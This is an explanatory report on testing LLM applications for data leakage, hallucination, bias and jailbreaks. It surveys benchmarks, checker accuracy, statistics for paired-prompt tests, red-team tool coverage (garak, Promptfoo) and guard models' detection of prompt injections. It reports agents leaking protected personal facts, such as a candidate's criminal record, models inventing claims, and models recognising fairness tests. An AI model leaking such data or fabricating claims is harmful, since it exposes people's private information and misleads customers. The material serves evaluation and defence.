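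PrivacyLens, an earlier benchmark, gives a model the whole history of a task and judges only its last action. *PrivacyFlow* reports that PrivacyLens-Live, which turned the same material into tasks with working tools, found substantially higher risks.

The largest of these tests, *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), has 936 tasks in eleven applications, including Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp. For each task, a written contract specifies which planted facts are protected, whom they concern and who must not receive them. A language model played people with strict, moderate and relaxed views of privacy, and a fact counted as protected only if the model judged in all three roles that sharing it would be wrong. The model also checked each contract against the text of a privacy policy or law.

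In one task, a recruiter asks the agent to email a hiring manager an update on where the candidates stand. The files the agent needs contain no injection, but they do include a note about one candidate's criminal record, which GPT-6 Astra copied into the email.

Each agent did every task five times. The table shows six of the twelve combinations of model and agent software.

| Model and software | Tasks completed | Leaked in the first run | Leaked in at least one of five |
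|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

All of them completed nearly every task, so an operator who checked only task completion would have seen no difference between them. The software changed Opus 5's leakage by 11 percentage points, which is a good reason to test the finished application and not just the model.

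The repeated runs also show that leaks are much more likely in some tasks than in others. If every task had the same 32.5% chance of a leak in each run, Opus 5 in Claude Code would have leaked data at least once in 86% of tasks, rather than the observed 46%. A company could find which of its own tasks leak data and fix those first.

These rates don't estimate how often agents leak data in ordinary work. Guo and colleagues worded the requests to encourage thoroughness, without asking for protected facts, and kept only tasks in which another agent, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenClaw, had leaked something. The labels seem fairly reliable. The judge and a human agreed on whether a leak had occurred in 46 of 50 sampled tasks, and the human agreed with 94.3% of the decisions to treat a fact as protected.

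The agents leaked least of the data that recognisers find most easily. On average they leaked 17.1% of credit-card details and 29.4% of US social security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. A card number has a format and a checksum, while a preference can take any wording, so a pattern-based recogniser would add the least protection for the data these agents leaked most often. But part of the gap may come from the labels. The human reviewer thought it reasonable to tell hotel staff about some of the preferences that the contracts protected, because this could help the staff serve the guest better.

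## Testing for hallucination and bias

An assistant can invent a refund period or treat one customer worse than another without anyone attacking it, because both faults can come from the model itself. The model generates likely text, which can be false. Its training text also associates names, dialects and jobs with particular groups of people, and these associations can affect its answer to an ordinary message.

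Models make unsupported claims even when the right document is in their context. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a leaderboard from the company Vectara that measures how faithfully models summarise a supplied text. In October 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. Newer models weren't always better. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

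### Unsupported claims and false claims

"Hallucination" covers two faults. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness, whether the supplied source supports a claim, from factuality, whether the claim is true. A claim can pass either test and fail the other, as these possible statements by the broadband assistant show.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Source supports it | "You have 14 days to cancel", from the current policy | "You have 30 days to cancel", from an outdated help page |
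| Source doesn't support it | A correct statement about consumer law that the policy never mentions | "You have 60 days to cancel" |

A groundedness check compares an answer only with its source, so it would pass a claim from the outdated page or from a page that an attacker had altered, and it would flag the correct statement about the law. A factual check would flag both claims and pass the statement about the law, but it needs an independent record of what is true. For *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), annotators compared 900 answers with reference answers and consulted outside sources when the reference answers didn't settle a claim. The broadband company rarely needs outside sources to check statements about its own rules, because its current policy determines whether a statement about the refund period is true.

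Testers also disagree about what counts as a hallucination. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026) counts an invented claim only if it is presented as fact. Annotators record a wrong answer as an ordinary error if it is worded as uncertain. *FaithBench* (2024), an earlier collection of summaries, has a separate label for claims that are true but absent from the source. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that the annotators called these claims "benign".

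Whether such claims are benign depends on the application. A customer benefits if the assistant correctly tells her about her legal rights, but nobody at the company has checked the statement, and the model's next one may be wrong. The company could add a page on consumer law to the assistant's sources so that a groundedness check could confirm the correct statements and flag the others.

### Checking one answer

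Suppose the policy has two sentences. The first lets customers cancel within 14 days of activation for a full refund, and the second says refunds will be paid within ten working days. When a customer asks about cancelling, the assistant's answer contains three claims.

| Claim | Relevant passage | Verdict | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| You can cancel within 14 days for a full refund. | First sentence | Supported | Yes |
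| You will have the money within three working days. | Second sentence | Contradicted | No |
| UK law lets consumers cancel most services they buy online within 14 days. | None | Not mentioned | Yes |

The checker first splits the answer into claims that make sense alone. For example, it has to rewrite "You will have the money within three working days" to mention the refund, or nobody could check the claim. Statements in test data often have the same problem. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, discarded about 42% of the statements they had collected from 14 benchmarks because a language model judged them ambiguous or impossible to verify out of context.

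Next, the checker looks for the passage that bears on each claim. *Deepchecks* (2026) describes a commercial testing tool that retrieves the parts of the source most relevant to each statement. This is trivial with a two-sentence policy, but in a long handbook the search may miss the right paragraph, and the checker would then flag a supported claim.

A classifier or an LLM judge then decides whether the passage supports the claim. Some checkers return only "supported" or "unsupported", so they would mark both the wrong payment date and the correct statement about the law as "unsupported". If a checker separates "contradicted" from "not mentioned", the company can block the wrong date and review the statement about the law.

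Finally, the checker combines the verdicts. It can report the share of claims that the source supports, here one in three, or give the whole answer its worst verdict, here "contradicted". Belikova and Rykov point out that the result depends on how the checker splits the text. If it divided the first claim into one about the 14 days and one about the full refund, the share would rise from 33% to 50%, although the answer hadn't changed. The worst verdict would stay the same, but with that method a single mistake by the checker could get a long, accurate answer marked "contradicted". Neither method considers how much a wrong claim would harm the customer.

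### How accurate the checkers are

The largest current comparison is LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 29,320 test claims from eleven datasets, each with a human label. Its leaderboard uses balanced accuracy, which *HalluGuard* (2025) defines as the average of two rates:

balanced accuracy = (share of supported claims passed + share of unsupported claims caught) / 2

The best published score in November 2026 was 79.45%, for nimble-v4-max, compared with 50% for guessing. Hobbs and Hinson, who work for the company that makes GauntletScore, report 79.51% for their own system, which combines three models. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 78.5% to 80.5%, so the two are effectively tied. *HalluGuard* lists 77.4% for MiniCheck-7B, a leading small checker in 2025, so the best score has improved by only about two points in a year.

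Two of the models inside GauntletScore, tested alone, each passed about 89% of supported claims but caught only about 67% of unsupported ones. If 100 of 1,000 claims were unsupported, such a checker would catch 67 of them and wrongly flag 99 of the 900 supported claims. It would also be hard to use with the worst-verdict method, because an answer with five supported claims would have about a 44% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.89<sup>5</sup>), assuming independent errors.

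Scores also differ greatly between the eleven datasets. The seven leading systems scored 59% to 61% on ExpertQA, not far above guessing, and 88% to 92% on REVEAL. The broadband company would learn little from the average unless its own answers resembled the mix of answers across all eleven datasets.

Another recent test used longer sources. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 answers that three models gave to questions with a reference text. About 35% of the answers contain a hallucination, but this doesn't measure how often the models hallucinate in general, because the researchers chose questions on which one model's answer shared few words with the correct one. They compared detectors on TRIVIA+ and older datasets. The judge in the table is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a fixed prompt, and the trained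 detector is Mistral-7B, which they fine-tuned separately for each dataset.

| Dataset | Where its errors come from | LLM judge, F1 | Trained detector, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | A model told to write wrong answers | 0.825 | 0.996 |
| RAGTruth | Models' own mistakes | 0.617 | 0.671 |
| TRIVIA+ | Models' own mistakes | 0.694 | 0.663 |

The trained detector is almost perfect on errors that a model was asked to write and much worse on natural ones. Deliberate errors seem to have a recognisable style, so a vendor's HaluEval score is little evidence of how well its detector catches mistakes in real answers. On TRIVIA+, the judge caught 82% of the answers with hallucinations, and 60% of the answers it flagged contained one. A newer model would probably do better as a judge, though the test doesn't show by how much.

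Every detector did worse on long reference texts. The judge's F1 fell from 0.712 on texts under 1,000 characters to 0.621 on texts over 5,000, and the trained detector's fell from 0.725 to 0.504. A customer's account history could easily exceed 5,000 characters.

Like injection detectors, groundedness checkers lose accuracy on unfamiliar material. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) trained a detector on general material, and its F1 was 0.915 on HaluEval but 0.52 on SciFact, a set of biomedical claims.

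RAGTruth was once the standard dataset for this task but is now mainly of historical interest. It contains 17,790 answers from six models of the GPT-4 and Llama 2 generation, according to *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025). It remains influential because newer datasets reuse it. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) takes about 41% of its examples from RAGTruth and warns that this favours detectors trained on RAGTruth.

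RAGTruth's labels also missed errors. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a revised version that marks hallucinations in 676 answers where the original marked none. In one case, an illness had affected 100 people (95 passengers and five crew), according to the source, but the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". Under the original labels, a detector that caught this mistake would have been scored as giving a false positive.

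### How far people agree on the labels

A checker's measured accuracy depends on human labels, and people don't always agree on whether a text supports a claim. Researchers usually report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the share of cases on which two people agree, and p<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each person uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

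In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), two reviewers judged whether 120 messages from business agents were grounded in the available evidence. They agreed on 114, or 95%. Because most of the messages were grounded, the reviewers would have agreed on about 62% by chance, so kappa was (0.95 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or 0.87. An automatic checker had flagged 60 of the messages as ungrounded. Both reviewers called 28 messages ungrounded and they disagreed on six, so at most 34 of the 60 flagged messages were ungrounded according to either reviewer. The checker therefore raised at least 26 false alarms by the reviewers' judgment.

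Agreement tends to be high when annotators have a short correct answer to compare with. Kappa was 0.81 in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* and between 0.94 and 0.98 in *Halluscoring 2026*. Long sources are harder for both people and detectors. After two rounds of training, individual annotators for TRIVIA+ were right about 77% of the time, and when two of them agreed, they were right 89% of the time. The researchers therefore collected up to six labels for each answer.

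Some automatic judges now agree with people nearly as well as people agree with each other. In *EverydayBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 and two annotators judged whether web pages supported 90 claims. Kappa averaged 0.71 between the model and the annotators, and was 0.81 between the two annotators. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) reports that three LLM judges agreed with one annotator on 90% to 95% of 101 claims. Gemini 3 Flash flagged all 46 claims that this annotator considered unsupported. But GPT-5.2 also flagged 12 claims that a second annotator, working on a different sample, had accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement.

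The strictness of a scorer can greatly change the result. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), two annotators rated 78 and 82 of 100 claims as supported, while the automatic scorer at first rated 32 as supported. The scorer had put many claims in a "partly supported" category that the annotators used less often. A company that relied on such a scorer would conclude that most of its assistant's claims were faulty.

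Two checkers can report similar overall rates and still disagree on many individual claims. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), one checker marked 51% of 9,226 claims as supported and another marked 52%, but their verdicts differed on about a quarter of the claims, roughly 2,300. Either checker might be good enough to compare two versions of an assistant, but at least one must often be wrong about individual claims, which matters when deciding which answers to block.

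Seo and colleagues tried to measure how many benchmark labels are wrong. They took 1,749 examples from the 14 benchmarks, picked out 344 on which capable models had disagreed with the human label for plausible reasons, and had two people review each. They judged 117 to be mislabelled and 159 to be ambiguous, together about 16% of the 1,749. In one ambiguous case, a claim was supported only if the reader knew that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. When they corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous examples, MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth.

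The reviewers read the models' reasoning before deciding, which may have made them too ready to side with the models. But even if only half of the corrections are right, a difference of a fraction of a point between two checkers on LLM-AggreFact doesn't show which is better. Label problems may also partly explain the poor scores on ExpertQA. In Seo and colleagues' sample from that dataset, review reduced the number of examples labelled unsupported from 50 to 29.

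### Biased statements and unequal treatment

A tester can recognise a biased statement from a single output, such as the assistant writing that customers from a certain country rarely pay their bills. The tester needs to compare many outputs to detect unequal treatment, like the different replies to Emily Clarke and Oluwaseun Adeyemi.

Question sets are the most common test for biased statements. The best known is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which has 58,492 questions according to *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025). Each has three possible answers: one that fits a stereotype, one that goes against it, and "unknown". In a question of this style, a 25-year-old and a 78-year-old might both phone about a new router, and the model has to answer which of them couldn't set it up. The correct answer is "unknown". A second version adds the missing fact, such as that the younger caller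 had plugged it in wrongly, and the model should then use that fact instead of the stereotype.

*MASCRDM* (2026) gives the usual formulas for the bias score. Let r be the share of stereotyped answers among all answers other than "unknown", and let A be the model's accuracy on the ambiguous questions:

score with the fact supplied = 100 × (2r − 1)

score without it = 100 × (1 − A) × (2r − 1)

Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 80 of 100 ambiguous questions, gives the stereotyped answer to 15 and the opposite answer to 5. Then r is 0.75, A is 0.8, and the score is 100 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 on a scale from −100 to 100.

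A bias score of zero can hide poor behaviour, so testers report accuracy alongside it. On ambiguous questions, a model that never answered "unknown" and guessed each way equally often would score zero, although it had no evidence for any of its guesses about people. A model that always answered "unknown" would also score zero on these questions, but it would answer wrongly once the missing fact was supplied.

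### Paired prompts

Testers check for unequal treatment by sending the LLM application pairs of messages that are identical except for a marker of group membership, usually a name. Economists developed the method by sending employers fictitious job applications. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) uses 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair have the same credit score, income and loan, but one has a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among white Americans.

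A bias test can easily change more than intended. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) tests software that grades call-centre staff, and includes a transcript in which "monica" becomes "dmitri volkov". This changes the apparent gender and national origin and adds a surname, so if the grade changed, nobody could tell which difference was responsible. A cleaner pair in the same study replaces only "sir" with "ma'am".

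A name may suggest age, class and religion as well as ethnicity, so testers use many names for each group and check that no single name produces the result.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the assistant approves refunds for 52% of complaints with one group's names and 48% of those with another's. To judge whether chance could explain the gap, a tester can divide it by its standard error:

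z = (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>) / √(2p(1 − p) / n)

Here p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the two approval rates, p is their average, and n is the number of independent cases in each group. With 1,000 cases per group, z = 0.04 / 0.0224, or about 1.8. This is below 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the tester couldn't rule out chance. With 2,500 per group, the same gap gives z = 0.04 / 0.0141, or about 2.8. A gap at least this large would occur by chance in only about one test in 200.

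A result below the limit isn't evidence of equal treatment. With 1,000 cases per group, the margin of error is about 4.4 percentage points, so a test that finds no gap is still compatible with a real gap of four points in either direction. A tester needs about 2,450 cases per group for an 80% chance of detecting a real four-point gap, and about 39,000 for a one-point gap.

The cases also have to be independent. A tester who wrote 250 complaints for each group and sent each one ten times would get 2,500 replies per group. If replies to the same complaint had a correlation of 0.5, those 2,500 would provide only as much information as about 455 independent cases, and z would fall from 2.8 to 1.2.

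Pairing can reduce the number needed. If both messages in a pair get the same decision, the pair shows no difference in treatment, so McNemar's test uses only the pairs with different decisions. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the first group's message succeeds, and c the number in which only the second group's does:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

With 1,000 pairs, approval rates of 52% and 48% mean b exceeds c by 40. If the decisions differ in 100 pairs, then b is 70, c is 30, and χ² is 15.2 (z = 3.9). The same gap was inconclusive with 1,000 unrelated cases per group, but here it is very unlikely to be chance, because pairing removes the variation between strong and weak complaints.

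*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, found that researchers rarely ran any statistical test.

### Studies of application decisions

The largest recent study of hiring decisions is *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* by Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026). They took about 6,000 real US job advertisements and wrote four pairs of fictitious candidates for each. The candidates in each pair differed only in their names, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively white. Fourteen models each evaluated 24,024 pairs, giving a one-word decision on whether to call each candidate.

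| Model | Gap in callback rate, percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 in favour of white names |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.14 in favour of Black names, not significant |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.70 in favour of Black names |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 1.04 in favour of Black names |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.01 in favour of Black names |

GPT-3.5-turbo gave different decisions in 1,396 pairs, favouring the white name in 953 and the Black name in 443. Nearly 95% of pairs got the same decision, so a tester who read a few dozen pairs would probably have noticed no bias. But an employer who used this model on 100,000 applications from each group would call about 2,100 more white applicants than Black applicants.

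Testing fourteen models also makes a false positive more likely. If none were biased, the chance that at least one would show a significant gap at the 5% level would be about 51%. A standard correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. After this correction, the small gaps for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast were no longer significant, but the gaps for seven other recent models still were.

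Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias has reversed between generations of models. The evidence for the newer generation is strong, but GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model in the older one, so the contrast could partly reflect something particular to that model. They also used only one prompt, and they turned off the GPT-5 models' step-by-step reasoning, which a real hiring system might leave on.

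Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, reached a different result with newer models. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applications, gave yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates four at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. For yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap was 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error under half a point.

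The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The second study averages its results over five models, and only one of them, Qwen3.5-397B, appears in both studies. A one-point gap in that model alone would add only 0.2 points to the average. The applications also differ, since Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 basic profiles for each kind of decision.

They also tested whether their method could detect a known bias by planting differences in the triage rankings. The analysis estimated a planted difference of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48. It estimated a planted difference of 0.10 as 0.08, with too much uncertainty to distinguish it from zero. The study is therefore good evidence against large gaps but weak evidence against small ones, particularly in the lending and triage rankings, where the data were least precise. The broadband company could run the same check by altering a known share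 of its test results.

Models often recognise an obvious test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed a model four identical applications under different names, it ranked them equal every time, and it did the same when only a hobby differed. Asked what such a request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test about 89% of the time. To get a usable result, the researchers had to mix the names among applications of different quality. Even then, list order had an estimated effect at least as large as any group difference, and the first candidate gained 0.11 places on average. A tester who always listed one group first could mistake this order effect for bias.

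### Whether benchmark bias predicts bias in use

The main objection to question sets such as BBQ is that customers don't ask assistants these kinds of questions, such as which of two strangers couldn't set up a router. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) called them "trick tests" and compared three such tests with realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, describing imaginary users of a product, and preparing exercises for people learning English. They measured how strongly each model linked occupations with men or women.

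Among the three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all three trick tests. On the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, fewer than the three expected by chance. The results for a second family of models were similar. The study covers only seven models, all now obsolete, and one type of bias, so it can't show that benchmarks never predict bias in use. But it does mean that anyone who claims benchmarks predict bias in use needs to provide evidence.

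In a newer study, *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) asked eight models to link Chilean surnames with social status, and then to assess applicants whose records were identical except for the surname. Gemini 3.6 Flash made the strongest association, assigning elite surnames a probability of high status 62 percentage points higher than common ones, but its assessments of the applicants hardly differed. Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.20. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the stronger evidence is individual cases like Gemini's, in which a model associated surnames with status but showed little sign of this in its decisions.

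*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) makes a related criticism of older benchmarks, which often can't distinguish a model that describes a stereotype from one that endorses it. A question set can't replace a test of the model's decisions, but it can still help find biased statements, since a model that readily picks stereotyped answers may also write them to customers.

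Realistic tests have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Lum and colleagues found that bias in one realistic task was a poor predictor of bias in another, so a fair result in hiring would be weak evidence that the broadband company's assistant handles refunds fairly. Added detail can also change the result. *AgentFairBench* (2026) cites an experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which instructions to avoid bias worked in a simple hiring test but stopped working once the prompts contained realistic context. The company would have to test its assistant with its own system prompt and tools, using past complaints with the names changed.

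Even that test would miss bias against customers whose group shows only in how they write. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) tested Rufus, Amazon's customer-service chatbot, and found that it gave worse answers to questions in minoritised dialects of English. Typing errors made the gap larger. Dialect tests are harder to build than tests that change a name, because collections of dialect text can also differ in formality and swearing. Unless the tester keeps these the same, a worse answer might be due to the customer's tone rather than their dialect.

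## Test suites and guards that cover several risks

Leakage, hallucination and bias each need their own test cases and grading method. A test suite combines such tests. It sends an application many prepared messages, grades the replies and reports how often the application failed. A guard checks live messages and can block them, as an injection detector does.

The tester chooses the cases in a suite, so they can know the right answers in advance. They can also ask the same question ten times, or send the same complaint under two names. A guard has to judge a single exchange while a customer waits. But a suite only covers a sample, and if the broadband assistant fails in 2% of cases, customers will keep meeting those failures until the company changes something. A guard can stop an individual failure, but a list of the messages it flagged doesn't show how many failures it missed.

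A company can use a test suite to measure a guard, as Geada (2026) does for the software company Red Hat in *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub*. Geada starts with manual trials of a guard and moves to tests on large risk datasets. Running the same suite with the guard on and off shows how many failures the guard prevents. The suite also needs harmless messages to count the guard's false alarms.

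### A jailbreak test, step by step

Red teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's *Red teaming* recommends doing this before deployment, alongside ordinary quality tests. Both are necessary, because testing only with hostile prompts would miss the mix-up between the two Sarah Khans.

To test for jailbreaks, a company first chooses a risk and writes down what counts as a failure. If its policy forbids the assistant from writing abusive messages about real people, for example, the company has to decide whether borderline replies count as failures, such as a refusal that repeats an insult from the request.

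The next step is to generate test cases. Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration*, part of the documentation for an open-source testing tool, separates plugins, which generate potentially harmful inputs, from strategies, which are techniques for delivering them. The tester also describes the application's purpose, which guides the generator. The company might write 20 requests for abusive messages and put each one in a plain form and four jailbreak forms, making 100 prompts. The plain forms are a baseline. If the assistant grants a request in its plain form, the tester can't attribute the failure to a jailbreak.

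The company also needs to test harmless requests, such as help with a firm complaint about a neighbour's building work, because otherwise an assistant that refused everything would get a perfect score. NVIDIA's free scanner garak includes a dummy model that always returns an empty reply. This model fails tests that require an answer, such as correcting a false claim, but it would presumably pass many of the others.

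The suite then sends the prompts to the application, ideally through the same interface that customers use, so that the test includes the system prompt, the tools and any guard. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so garak collects ten replies per prompt by default. If a jailbreak works one time in ten, a single attempt will miss it 90% of the time, and ten independent attempts will all miss it 35% of the time. With 100 prompts, the company gets 1,000 replies.

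Software grades the replies. garak calls its graders detectors, although they examine a model's output, not its input. Most use a classifier or look for keywords, according to garak's *FAQ*. Each gives a score, and the default threshold for a failure is 0.5, according to garak's *Scan evaluation*. Keyword graders can be very narrow. One described in garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* looks for a label that a well-known jailbreak tells the model to put in its answer. A model that wrote the forbidden content but left out the label would pass.

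Finally, a person reviews the results and can overturn the grader's verdicts, since garak's log contains every prompt, reply and score. The reviewer should also read some of the passes, because the grader may have missed failures. After changing the application, the company reruns the old cases along with new ones, because a fix may work only on the wording that exposed the problem.

### What the tools cover

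Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* lists 157 plugins in six categories. The table compares them with the probes (sets of attack prompts) in the package description of garak 0.15.0.

| Risk | garak | Promptfoo |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks and harmful content | Known jailbreaks, requests a model should refuse | Many kinds of harmful content, with a choice of delivery strategies |
| Prompt injection | Direct and encoded injections | Overrides of the system prompt, indirect injections, poisoned documents and memory |
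| Hidden instructions revealed | Not listed | System-prompt extraction, discovery of tools |
| Personal data leaked | Replay of training data, cross-site attacks | Direct requests, databases, session data, leaks between sessions |
| Hallucination | Invented software packages, false claims, questions too complex to answer | Invented facts and citations |
| Bias | Slurs and toxic text | Age, disability, gender and race |

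Garak may have a test even where it is marked "Not listed." NVIDIA's *Probe reference* includes probes that the package description omits, such as one that delivers its attack as audio. By October 2026, garak's developers were also working on version 0.17.2.

Microsoft's red team develops a third tool, PyRIT. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) singles out its extensibility, so its coverage probably depends more on what a tester builds with it.

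The tests listed under a risk may not measure that risk well. Promptfoo describes its HarmBench plugin as a test of prompt injection, but Fomin classifies HarmBench as a set of harmful requests. A company that ran only this plugin would learn whether its assistant refuses harmful requests, but little about whether it follows instructions in an attacker's email.

One of garak's hallucination tests checks whether code written by the model imports packages that exist. The default list of real packages dates from December 2021. An old list can cause false positives, according to garak, because a package published later may look invented. Even with an up-to-date list, the test wouldn't show whether the broadband assistant invents refund periods.

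Promptfoo's telecoms plugins are closer to what the company needs. They cover wrong billing information, disclosure of customer records and changes to a service that the customer didn't authorise. But many of them test compliance with US rules, so a British company would have to check the cases against British law and its own prices. Promptfoo lists access-control tests as not applicable when all users have the same role, but the broadband company should run them anyway, because each customer should be able to see only her own record.

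The scores are also hard to compare. Garak's FAQ answers "No" to the question of whether the tool's results are scientifically valid. A higher pass rate is better, but comparing two probes or averaging across them is meaningless. Promptfoo's *Types of LLM vulnerabilities* warns that attack success rates from different tools depend heavily on the number of attempts, the prompts and the judge.

garak partly gets around this problem by comparing a model with a reference group on the same probe and grader:

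z = (model's pass rate − group's mean pass rate) / group's standard deviation

The result is relative to the reference models. If they pass 40% of attempts on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a model that passes 60% has a z of 1. That model is clearly better than average but still fails 40% of the time. The result also depends on which models are in the reference group. garak includes no more than two models from any provider and prefers models with openly available weights, so a closed model may be compared with rather different competitors.

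### When the grader is wrong

Suppose 2% of the 1,000 replies in the jailbreak test break the company's rule. The grader catches 90% of those (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of the acceptable replies (its specificity).

| | Real failures | Acceptable replies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as failures | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Recorded as passes | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The suite records a failure rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and only 18 of the 67 recorded failures (27%) are real. The errors also make improvement harder to detect, because if the company halved the true failure rate to 1%, the recorded rate would fall only to about 5.9%.

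A tester who knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity can correct the overall rate:

true rate = (recorded rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The formula gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85, or 2%. When failures are rare, the correction is very sensitive to errors in the assumed specificity. If the tester assumed 93% instead of 95%, the formula would give −0.4%, which is impossible. The correction also doesn't identify which of the 67 replies are real failures.

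A person can remove the 49 false findings by reading all 67. The two missed failures are harder to find because they are among 933 passes. A reviewer who read 100 of those passes at random would have about a 20% chance of finding at least one of the two.

garak's developers have tested some of their graders on labelled replies, with labels partly from people and partly from language models. They rank the graders by F1 and call anything above 0.8 "Excellent". But F1 depends on how common failures are in the labelled data. The grader in this example would have an F1 of 0.92 if half the labelled replies were failures, and 0.41 if 2% were, which is only "Moderate" on garak's scale. A company therefore needs to know a grader's sensitivity and specificity as well as its F1.

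False findings also accumulate across a large suite. Suppose the company ran all 157 of Promptfoo's plugins, with ten cases each, on an application that never failed. If the same grader judged every reply and its errors were independent, it would still report at least one failure for about 63 of the plugins.

### What a run without failures shows

If a suite runs 200 independent cases and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be well above zero. Let p be that rate, and assume for now that the grader makes no mistakes. The chance of 200 passes in a row is (1 − p)<sup>200</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

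p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/200</sup> ≈ 1.5%

If a system passes all 200 tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5% at 95% confidence, or about 150 failures in 10,000 similar conversations.

Repeated replies to the same prompt give less assurance than separate cases. According to garak's package description, a result of 840/840 means the tool collected 840 replies and found all of them acceptable. At ten replies per prompt, they came from only 84 prompts. The upper limit on the failure rate would be about 0.4% if all the replies were independent, but 3.5% if the ten replies to a prompt always agreed, because there would then be only 84 independent cases. The right figure is somewhere in between, and it applies only to attacks like those in the suite.

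A perfect result can also mean that the grader is too lenient. A grader with 95% specificity would wrongly flag ten of 200 acceptable replies on average, and the chance that it would flag none is less than 1 in 20,000. Before trusting a run without failures, the company should give the grader some replies that break the rule and check that it flags them.

### Guard models with several categories

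Some guard models check live traffic for several risks at once. Shire and Kim say Meta trained Llama Guard 3-1B, a small language model in its family of guards, on a general list of safety categories. IBM's Granite Guardian looks for risks in prompts, replies and whole conversations. Operators can add their own criteria, so the broadband company could tell it to flag any promise of a refund that the policy doesn't allow. The latest version can write out its reasoning before it gives a score or give only the score, which should be faster.

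A guard that reads the reply and its source text can check for failures that an input detector can't observe. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* claims that Granite Guardian can match specialised hallucination detectors, and IBM reports that it ranked in the top three on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard in October 2025. A public leaderboard is better evidence than a vendor's own test, but even the best systems on this one score below 80% in balanced accuracy. The leaderboard also doesn't test whether a guard can detect leaks or bias.

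Independent tests show that broad guards can be weak at detecting injections. LlamaGuard missed most indirect injections in Fomin's comparison, and Shire and Kim's PIDS-Bench provides further evidence. In the table, the rates for ordinary harmless texts are calculated from each detector's F1 and detection rate on the main test. The reformatted texts are harmless texts that Shire and Kim altered to stress the detectors, by wrapping them in JSON, padding them with other text or adding an opening like a system prompt.

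| Detector | Injections caught | Ordinary harmless texts flagged | Harmless stress texts flagged | Reformatted harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 42.0% | about 6% | 18.0% | 22.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 36.9% | under 1% | 15.2% | 33.2% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 85.8% | about 5% | 21.6% | 45.3% |
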